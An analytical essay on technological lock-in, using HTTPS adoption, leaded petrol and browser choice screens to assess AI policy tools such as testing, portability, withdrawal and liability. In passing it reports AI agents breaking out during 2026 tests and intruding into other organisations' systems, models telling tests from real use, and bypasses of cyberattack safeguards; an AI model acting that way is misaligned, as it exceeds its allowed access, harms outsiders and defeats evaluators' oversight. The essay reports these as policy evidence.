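If 64% of people think AI is developing too fast and at least 60% have used an AI platform in the past year, at least 24% must belong to both groups. That overlap includes free users. Paying customers alone don't prove any inconsistency between people's views and their behavior, because they are only 2.9% of consumers in the card study, or 4.5% in PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026), and all of them could belong to the 36% who didn't tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

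Those people aren't necessarily hypocritical. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription gives up a useful product and reduces OpenAI's revenue by about one part in 200 million. AI still develops as fast, and the person's colleagues still have their chatbots. A person can sensibly keep the subscription and also support a rule that would slow every company down.

The purchases show that concern about the pace of AI development, however common, puts little commercial pressure on any one laboratory. The same is true of concern about harms to outsiders that one customer can't prevent by switching. Because no company sells a slower pace, the purchases don't measure how much people would give up for it.

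## How entrenched technologies were displaced: web encryption, unleaded petrol and browser choice

Customers who leave one at a time rarely displace a technology with a large lead, but such technologies do sometimes disappear. In 2015 most web pages travelled unencrypted, and five years later almost none did. Nearly all petrol contained lead in the 1970s, and no country sells leaded petrol for cars today. European regulators achieved much less when they required Microsoft, and later Apple and Google, to let people choose a browser.

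### What it costs to reverse a lead

Arthur's model gives a rough idea of how much it takes to displace an entrenched technology. As before, R-adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, S-adopters value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Suppose A has 120 adopters and B has 20.

| Next adopter | Value of A | Value of B | Subsidy needed to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
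| S | 8 + 12 = 20 | 10 + 2 = 12 | more than 8 |
| R | 10 + 12 = 22 | 8 + 2 = 10 | more than 12 |

Subsidising only S-adopters wouldn't reverse the lead, because R-adopters would keep joining A just as fast. A government that wanted B to win would have to pay both types until B was about 20 ahead. The subsidy shrinks as B catches up, but if the two types arrived alternately, the total would be about 525 units. If the government had started when A was 30 ahead, it would have paid about 67 units.

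The subsidy may be unnecessary if there is a converter, which is economists' term for anything that lets users of one technology benefit from another's network. Suppose that B's users can reach A's network as well as their own, but A's users can't reach B's. A's lead then no longer puts B at a disadvantage. B's network is now worth 14, so B is worth 24 to an S-adopter and 22 to an R-adopter. S-adopters choose B without a subsidy, and R-adopters are indifferent. After one more person adopts B, R-adopters prefer it too.

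If the converter worked in both directions, each type would go back to its natural favourite. That would end the lock-in but leave A in use.

A's owner has a reason to prevent all this. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Farrell and Saloner (1992) found that the only supplier of one of the technologies may gain by making conversion costly. They also found that converters can make matters worse. For example, people who can get by with an imperfect converter might stop trying to agree on a single standard, and then all of them would put up with the converter's faults.

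Even when no owner blocks a switch to a better technology, firms may not want to switch first. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, analyzed whether an industry can get stuck with an inferior standard. They found that it can't if all firms have the same preferences and know it, because the first to switch can count on the others to follow. But if firms are unsure what the others want, they may all wait even when they would all be better off switching, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

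### Web encryption

Anyone who controls part of the network between a website and its visitor can read or alter a page sent over HTTP, the web's original protocol. HTTPS encrypts the page and checks that it comes from the right site. Netscape introduced it in the 1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Twenty years later, 55 to 70% of page loads still used plain HTTP, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019).

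The main obstacle to web encryption was that each site needed a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity to browsers. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one covering a single domain. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them. The site's owner bore the expense and the work, while much of the benefit went to visitors, who seldom noticed whether a page was encrypted. Network effects were a smaller obstacle because browsers could open both encrypted and unencrypted pages, so a site that switched kept its visitors.

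Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began issuing free certificates in December 2015. Its software checks that an applicant controls the domain, then issues and renews the certificate without human help. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019, and it had 13 full-time staff that May.

Most of those domains' owners probably never decided whether to use encryption. Around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many switched on HTTPS for every customer. Half of the names on Let's Encrypt's certificates belonged to sites in ten networks. One hosting group, Unified Layer, accounted for nearly 34 million sites, or 27% of the publicly accessible names.

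Aas and colleagues, most of whom helped to create Let's Encrypt, credit it with much of the growth in HTTPS. Their claim is convincing for the number of sites using HTTPS, but less so for the amount of browsing. Among users of a test version of Firefox, only 3.6% of new secure connections used a Let's Encrypt certificate. The busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere and could easily afford them, so something else must have led many of them to switch to HTTPS.

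In 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, though the effect is hard to separate from that of free certificates, which arrived soon afterwards. In 2018 its Chrome browser started to label every unencrypted page "Not Secure". Most of the busy sites still using HTTP, among them the BBC, IMDb and Fox News, switched to HTTPS in 2018 and 2019, according to *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. The timing is consistent with the label having prompted the switch, although some of these sites may have been planning it anyway.

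The "Not Secure" label probably influenced site owners more than visitors. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on Chrome's security, notes that users can overlook such labels, and that the label appears only after the connection has exposed their data. But a business doesn't want its customers to see "Not Secure" beside its name.

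Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of encrypted page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Progress then stalled for five years. Some of the remaining pages were technically difficult to encrypt. For example, nobody owns the local address of a home router, so there is no owner to issue a certificate to. Some companies had never got round to switching, although it wouldn't have been especially difficult.

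In October 2026 Google went further, and Chrome now asks users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site. Google could take this step, its strongest, only once unencrypted sites were rare. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week. In 2015, the warnings would have interrupted people constantly, and users could have moved to a browser without them.

HTTPS protects the connection to a site but doesn't show that whoever runs the site can be trusted. Aas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, use HTTPS.

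### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Exhaust spread the lead to everyone nearby, whether or not they drove. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, say that people didn't know the dangers. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, point out that there were warnings from the start, when lead additives poisoned workers at a New Jersey refinery, killing five. Both accounts may be right, since researchers established the harm to children from ordinary traffic much later.

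The first effective rule had a different purpose, which was to reduce smog. American law required new cars to have catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins these converters, so they made new cars incompatible with the old fuel, which is the opposite of what economists mean by a converter. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made all but the smallest petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Otherwise, few stations would have stocked unleaded fuel before any cars needed it, and nobody would have bought those cars before stations sold it.

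Drivers still had a reason to put leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded, because unleaded cost about 7 cents a gallon more. To prevent this, regulators required new cars to have fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit.

Leaded petrol would have died out as old cars wore out, but EPA sped this up by limiting how much lead refineries could use.

| Date | Main limit for refineries |
|---|---|
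| October 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| July 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1986 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol |
| January 1996 | Lead banned in petrol for motor vehicles |

The 1979 limit on average lead content gave refineries an incentive to make more unleaded petrol. A refinery that made equal amounts of leaded and unleaded petrol could put one gram of lead into each leaded gallon and still average 0.5 grams per gallon.

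From late 1982 refineries could also trade rights to use lead. Under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that made a million gallons of leaded petrol could use 1.1 million grams of lead. If it used only 800,000, it could sell the rights to the other 300,000 to a refinery with older equipment. In the early years the right to use a gram typically cost less than 1 cent, so the buyer would have paid less than $3,000. In 1985 EPA began to let refineries save unused rights for later. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving rights cut the cost of the programme by hundreds of millions of dollars.

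Trading also made the limits politically possible. The Reagan administration had planned to relax them, and small refineries complained that they couldn't comply in time. But some large refiners had already paid for equipment that replaced lead, and realised that weaker rules would help their competitors. Trading gave the large refiners something to sell and small refineries more time. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, describes the resulting consensus as more important than the money saved.

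Because the rules were flexible, about 600 fuel blenders, mostly large service stations, found they could create lead rights by adding alcohol to leaded petrol. Their reports were full of errors, and some firms sold rights based on fuel that didn't exist. In 1987 alone, the EPA proposed more than $54 million in penalties.

EPA expected the final reduction to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits worth $7.8 billion. It expected three-quarters of the benefits to come from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, for which the evidence was newest and least certain. Without the blood pressure benefits, the expected benefits were still about three times the cost.

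Some of those benefits went to drivers, whom EPA expected to save $1.1 billion on repairs and fuel because lead corrodes engines and exhausts. Those savings alone exceeded the cost to refiners, yet drivers had not abandoned leaded petrol by themselves. They saw the price at the pump, but the damage appeared years later, with nothing on the repair bill to link it to lead. Leaded petrol in the 1980s is therefore a much better candidate than QWERTY for what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, because a better option was available, its benefits exceeded its cost, and EPA had worked this out before acting.

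The health benefits were large. The median blood lead level of American children aged 1 to 5 fell from 15.0 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 3.0 in 1988–94 and 0.6 in 2017–20, according to *PHY4.A Lead in the blood of children*. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that 99.8% of young children were above 5 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s. American health authorities now treat 3.5 as high enough to call for action.

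Unleaded petrol wasn't the only cause of the fall in blood lead, since the United States also banned lead from household paint and plumbing. But blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in petrol from year to year, and Angrand and colleagues found that it also declined in other countries after they removed lead from petrol. EPA's *Biomonitoring* reports that the largest part of the American decline came between the 1970s and the 1990s, and attributes later progress mainly to work on old paint.

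American rules didn't protect people in other countries. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries were still using leaded petrol in 2002. The programme then led a campaign that helped governments test blood, upgrade refineries and overcome opposition from fuel dealers and lead producers. Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, nearly half a century after American stations had to start selling unleaded petrol. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

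Leaded petrol kept polluting the air even after it was phased out, because lead from exhausts had settled in the soil and wind still stirs it up. Chen and colleagues report that old petrol lead contributes about 30 to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles.

### Browser choice screens

Microsoft supplied its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, so people who bought a Windows computer had to find any other browser themselves. In December 2009 Microsoft settled a competition case with the European Commission by promising to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of browsers. From March 2010, users whose default was Internet Explorer saw a screen with 12 browsers to pick from.

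The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the screen by that November. That count doesn't show whether people kept using the browsers or would have found them without the screen.

Market shares suggest that the choice screen had a smaller effect. StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic, put Chrome's share in Europe at about 5% in December 2009 and 15% a year later. Chrome's worldwide share rose from about 4% in September 2009 to 12% in September 2010. Both shares roughly tripled, although most of the world had no choice screen. Chrome's speed and Google's heavy advertising probably explain most of the growth.

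A better test came by accident, when a fault in a Windows update kept the choice screen from about 15 million users for more than a year, until July 2012. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported that its downloads fell by more than half during that time and recovered when the screen came back. Mozilla had an interest in showing harm, but the pattern is good evidence that the screen brought rivals some users. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise.

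The European Union tried again with the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for the largest technology platforms. Since March 2024 it has required Apple and Google to show browser choice screens on phones. Some small browsers grew quickly at first. Aloha told Reuters that its users in the European Union rose by 250% that month. A browser can grow that fast and still have a tiny market share, since 250% growth from 0.1% of users brings it to only 0.35%. A year later, Chrome and Safari still accounted for the great majority of mobile browsing in Europe.

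A choice screen shown during phone setup reaches only people who are setting up a new phone. If a quarter of users do so in a given year and the screen changes the choice of one in ten of them, the market shifts by 2.5 percentage points. Most of the people who see the screen but don't change their choice pick a name they know.

A search engine experiment in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, helps explain why. Requiring some Google users to choose between Google and Microsoft's Bing raised Bing's share by only about 1 percentage point. The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and about a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. People may therefore stay with the leading product because they have never properly tried another, and choosing from a list doesn't give them that experience.

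In Arthur's model a choice screen would change nothing, because once A is 100 adopters ahead, even an S-adopter who carefully compares the two picks A. A dominant browser is easier to displace. Almost any browser can open almost any page, so the leader's advantage rests mainly on habit and on being there first. Internet Explorer lost its lead to a single rival, Chrome, which passed it worldwide in 2012 and became dominant in turn.

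### Who could act, and at what price

| | Web encryption | Leaded petrol in the United States | Browser choice in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A nonprofit, hosting companies and browser makers | EPA, backed by law | The European Commission |
| Main cost | Running a free certificate service, and some work for site owners | About $600 million a year for refiners, by EPA's estimate | One extra screen for users |
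| Time | About five years to reach 95% or more of page loads | 21 years from the first cars that needed unleaded to the ban | No clear displacement by the screens themselves |
| Is the old technology still usable? | Yes, after a warning | Not in road vehicles | Yes, with one tap |

Unencrypted web traffic and leaded petrol disappeared because somebody changed the default for people who made no decision. A small business got encryption from its hosting company, and a driver who bought a new car got one that took only unleaded. The browser choice screen instead left the decision to the same people whose habits had kept the leading browser in front.

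The browser makers and hosting companies could act without a new law, and their changes took effect across borders. But their power depended on having alternatives that cost their own customers almost nothing. Removing lead from petrol was a real expense for refiners and benefited other people's children, and no company had both the power and a commercial reason to impose that expense on every refiner. Governments had to do it, and each government's rules applied only in its own country.

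Keeping unencrypted connections usable made the move to encryption easier, because sites that had not switched kept their visitors. It also left part of the web unencrypted, and that part hardly shrank for five years. EPA likewise kept leaded petrol available for older cars until few were left, but children went on breathing the lead in the meantime. In both cases the officials or engineers in charge already knew which technology was better and had a working version of it. The Commission, by contrast, wanted competition between browsers and had no particular winner in mind.

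## Measures that could reverse early lock-in in AI

Governments can weaken an early lead in AI by slowing the growth of worse systems, making developers improve the next version, or reducing what customers lose by switching. Most of these measures already exist somewhere in law.

| Measure | What it changes | In force in December 2026 | Reach over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Which systems grow, and how developers alter successors | EU duties for large models; voluntary testing in the US | Covers the original developer, but hardly anyone who modifies the model |
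| Portability and common interfaces | The cost of leaving | Several EU laws, with gaps for AI memory | Customers can already keep and move the model, but not always the data around it |
| Restriction and withdrawal | Which systems grow, and how developers alter successors | EU powers, so far unused; US export controls, used in June 2026 | Can stop official distribution, but not existing copies |
| Purchasing rules | Which systems grow | Scattered government rules | Works if suppliers reveal which model they built on |
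| Liability and insurance | The price of harming outsiders | New EU product rules from 9 December 2026 | Reaches companies that sell products, but not hobbyists or anonymous attackers |

### Disclosure and independent testing

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must document how they built and tested a model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, they must also look for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

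Ordinary buyers see little of the information that European rules require from AI developers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers give regulators a technical file on request and give a separate set of documents to companies that build on the model. Only the training summary is public, and it doesn't include how often an assistant gives dangerous advice. The European rules therefore work mainly by making developers correct their models whatever customers want, which is an advantage where customers don't care about the harm.

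American testing is less formal. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Buyers learn what the government finds in such tests only if someone publishes the results.

Publishing test results might not be enough. In Ely and Szentes's model, even very accurate monitoring fails when each buyer acts alone. An accurate test can also give qualities the wrong weights. Suppose a test gives coding 80% of the marks and safety 20%, while customers need both equally. Assistant X scores 0.9 on coding and 0.5 on safety, and assistant Y scores 0.7 and 0.9. X gets the higher mark, 0.82 to 0.74, but customers would be better off with Y, which scores 0.80 to X's 0.70 when both qualities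 count equally. More precise measurement would not change the test's ranking.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI market, assuming a mismatch between tests and customers' needs. Six developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, with up to 13 tests in use. Developers learned from their results which skills the tests rewarded. When the testers kept the questions and the weighting secret, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction narrowed on most tests but widened on a few. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, but it gives some reason to doubt that secret questions are enough to make a test trustworthy.

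The developer of a free, fully open model doesn't have to write the documents for regulators or for companies that build on it, unless the model is in the top class. Most downloaded open-weight models are small and probably qualify for this exemption, provided that their licences are open enough.

People who modify a model have even fewer duties. In the Commission's interpretation, they take on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵, enough to train another top-class model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation gets shorter as models pass from one developer to the next, and the Act does little to stop this.

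Other rules apply to the finished product, whatever model it uses. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban protects people who never chose the system. But the EU has postponed its broader rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products it already regulates.

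### Portability and common interfaces

A company that would gain $60,000 by moving to a safer product will stay with its current supplier if moving costs $80,000. If better portability halved that cost, the company would leave, so the supplier would have a reason to fix its mistakes first.

Chat history is the easiest thing to move. ChatGPT users can download their conversations. Anthropic also offers a prompt that people can paste into another assistant to get a list of what it has stored about them, which they can then give to Claude. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

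Three European laws help, and each has a gap.

- **The General Data Protection Regulation** lets people obtain the personal data they have provided, in a form that other software can read. Regulators include records of a person's activity but exclude conclusions that a company has drawn from them. A user can therefore take old messages to a new assistant, but has a weaker claim to the profile that the old one built up.
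- **The Digital Markets Act** goes further and requires continuous, free access to such data, but only from the largest platforms and only for listed types of service. The list includes search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but has no separate entry for chatbots or AI models. A chatbot is covered only if the Commission fits it into one of the listed types and designates its maker.
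- **The Data Act** has given customers of cloud services a right to switch since September 2025, and it abolishes switching charges in January 2027. Its definition probably covers many AI products that companies rent over the internet. Customers can take the data that their own use generated, but not the supplier's trade secrets. An agent's written notes on how a company approves invoices should therefore be portable, while a model that the supplier has tuned on those invoices may not be.

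The Digital Markets Act may matter more for access to phone features than for access to data. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features that its own Gemini uses. Without this access, even a better assistant may be unable to do what the preinstalled one does.

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI customers switch because switching has become easier. The card data suggest that private users already leave fairly readily, so easier switching probably helps companies that have built agents into their work the most. Portability also makes it as easy to move to a more flattering assistant as to a safer one. The files are also sensitive, because a thief could use one to learn a lot about its owner and everyone the owner had discussed.

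A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs these laws less. But if it rents the model through another company's product, the memory and workflows in that product can make it just as hard to leave.

### Restriction and withdrawal in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk from its model, or to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers a remedy first, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. A binding promise changes the next version of the model while keeping the model available to users.

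*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the steps before that. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and then test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for refusing to supply information or access is 1% or €7.5 million.

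A fine of 3% of OpenAI's current revenue, which is about $50 billion a year, would be about $1.5 billion. Whether this deters a company depends on how likely the fine is. If a violation were worth $500 million to the company, it would profit on average if its chance of paying the full fine were below one in three.

That chance is hard to judge because the AI Office has not yet fined anyone under these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers available if discussions are not enough. Christoph says the unit for the most powerful models is small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 staff by 2030.

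The first serious test of the EU's AI Act may come soon. During tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. So far it has only asked the two companies for information. The incidents harmed outsiders, so customers have little reason to punish the companies. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers what happened during tests.

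### The withdrawal of Fable 5

American officials acted faster, using a law written for another purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which many people regarded as the most advanced model in the world, and the related Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models. According to Fortune (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

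Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. It understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic believed the demonstration of this bypass had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

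The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a notice in Claude's system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a new filter to block attempts to exploit software. The order therefore changed the product as well as interrupting its growth.

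*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that tracked the text models processed through OpenRouter, is the best available evidence on what users did. The table's volumes for Anthropic are calculated from the post's totals and shares.

| Week in June 2026 | Text processed by all models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume (trillion tokens) | Share of Zhipu's GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
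| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

The post presents this as GLM taking Anthropic's business, but that reading depends on starting from the week Fable 5 came out. Compared with the week before, Anthropic lost only 1.5 percentage points of share, and its volume was more than a fifth higher. Most of its OpenRouter customers evidently kept using Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

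GLM's share also rose less than the post suggests. The post puts it at zero before the withdrawal, but its own daily figures for an older GLM model imply between 1% and 2%. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 within days of the withdrawal, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The new model would surely have gained users anyway, so we can't tell from the figures how many came because of the order.

The episode shows that a government can remove a leading closed model in an evening. It is a poor test of whether removal can reverse lock-in, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and had built little around it. Companies that lost a model after a year of daily use would provide a better test.

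If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the order would have come too late.

### Purchasing rules

A large customer can refuse to buy AI systems that harm outsiders, even if other customers don't care. Suppose two models are equally good and cost the same. If 90 of 100 buyers ignore safety and split evenly, and the other 10 insist on the safer model, the safer model leads by 55 buyers to 45. But if the less safe model is cheaper and all 90 prefer it, the safer model gets only the 10 buyers who insist on it. Purchasing rules are therefore most powerful when rival models are similar in quality and price.

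Governments can impose such rules on themselves without passing a law for everyone else. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs federal agencies to avoid depending on one AI supplier, for instance by securing the right to move their data. The chairs of the two House committees want a stricter rule that would bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

The main difficulty with open-weight models is that buyers may not know which model a product is built on, as with Cursor's Composer 2. If buyers required suppliers to name the base model, they could apply the same safety standard to open-weight derivatives as to closed products.

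A government can also use its purchasing power to press AI companies to loosen the limits on their systems. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Claude, and a company that depended on Pentagon contracts would have had a reason to agree.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay people it has harmed, including people who never bought anything from it. In Arthur's model, an early charge for the full 3 units of harm was enough to outweigh R-adopters' preference for A, which was worth 2. Liability could act as such a charge if sellers passed the cost on, but it would outweigh that preference only if more than two-thirds of the harm led to payment. If only half of the victims won in court, the expected charge would be 1.5, and R-adopters would still choose A.

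The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes injured people more likely to win in court. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect or that it caused the damage, a court may presume what the victim cannot prove. The directive covers injury, certain psychological harm and some loss of property or data.

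The directive exempts developers who give software away outside any commercial activity. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is still responsible for that product, so the directive can apply when the software is an open-weight model. It helps victims of hacking much less, because the hacker is usually hard to find and the model may have worked as designed.

Some proposals deal with harm too large or too rare for ordinary lawsuits. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra damages for smaller accidents that show a company was risking a catastrophe. Without these damages, a company may ignore a disaster that would bankrupt it, since it can't lose more than it owns. The proposal would be difficult to apply because judges and juries would have to estimate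 the probability of an event that has never happened.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) draws on nuclear power to propose that leading AI developers carry compulsory insurance and be liable for catastrophes, without proof of fault, up to a limit. Insurers could then demand safety measures before covering a model. The limit makes the risk easier to insure, but outsiders or taxpayers would bear any harm beyond it.

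Insurance turns a rare future loss into a bill that a manager sees every year. In a hypothetical example, one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $500 million of damage, so a fair premium is $500,000. A safer model has a 1 in 5,000 chance, so its premium is $100,000. The company saves $400,000 a year by choosing the safer model, even if all the potential victims are people outside the company.

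Insurers need to know those probabilities, however, and AI models change faster than claims accumulate. Thousands of customers can also use the same model, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them in the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. If insurers withdraw, compulsory insurance could become a ban on any company that can't pay for its own losses.

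### Objections to intervention

Regulation can protect the leading AI companies because compliance costs about the same whatever a firm's size. A bill of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of OpenAI's revenue but 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. The EU reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for the most powerful models. A small challenger faces those duties only when it is ready to compete with the leaders, but that is also when the extra cost could do the most to stop it.

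Large companies also help to write the rules. Developers worked with the Commission on a Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as evidence of compliance. The Commission has more trust in companies that sign, and those that don't, such as Meta, can expect more questions. This is sensible if the code describes good practice, but if it merely describes what the largest companies already do, it gives them an advantage without improving their models.

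This objection mostly does not apply to portability and interoperability, because they make it easier for a newcomer to win the leader's customers. It partly applies to liability, which favours safer firms but also richer ones that can afford lawyers and insurance premiums.

A rule can also lock in the wrong standard. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a law requiring one particular test could reward models for recognising it. In its protest over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every way around its safeguards, and that requiring this of everyone would halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, because a standard that every leading model fails can't be used to choose between them.

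In the same statement, Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts, so it does not object to withdrawal as such. By Anthropic's account, the June order lacked most of these features. The public never saw evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models people used in its place.

Restrictions may also push users towards models that nobody controls. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American technology. Zhipu's founder called the restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that GLM-5.2 was fully open. Anyone who switched to it because of the order replaced a model with a possible weakness in its safeguards with one whose refusals any user can remove.

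This objection is strong against an order that removes one closed model without restricting the alternatives, but weaker against rules for products. Under the European liability rules, a company that sells a defective product is responsible whichever model the product uses, so the company can't avoid liability by switching to an open-weight model.

### Acting before a lead forms or after

In Arthur's model, reversing technology A's lead over technology B cost about 67 units when A was 30 adopters ahead and about 525 when it was 100 ahead. But a government that acts early may back the wrong technology. Suppose it would later pay 525 to undo whichever mistake had taken hold. If q is the probability that B is better, waiting costs 525q on average, while backing B now costs an average of 67 + 525(1 − q). Acting early is cheaper if q is above about 56%.

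This is a low bar, and continuing harm during the wait would lower it further. But the calculation assumes that the government would correct its own error. Officials who have promoted a standard for years may be reluctant to admit that it failed, and companies that have invested in it will lobby to keep it. If the government never corrected the error, a wrong early choice could cost far more than 525.

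Portable memory, common interfaces and liability for actual damage are useful whichever AI system turns out to be better, so there is little reason to delay them. There is a stronger case for waiting to set technical standards or withdraw models, because both require officials to know which system is worse. Europe has partly done the reverse. It has had the power to withdraw models since August 2026, but none of the three relevant laws clearly covers AI memory yet.

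Regulators need to act on an open-weight model before it is published. The EU AI Act helps a little, because developers, including those of open-weight models, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's top class. The notice could arrive months before the release. In that time, the Commission would have to test the model and persuade the developer to fix any serious fault, and a developer with no business in Europe might not reply.
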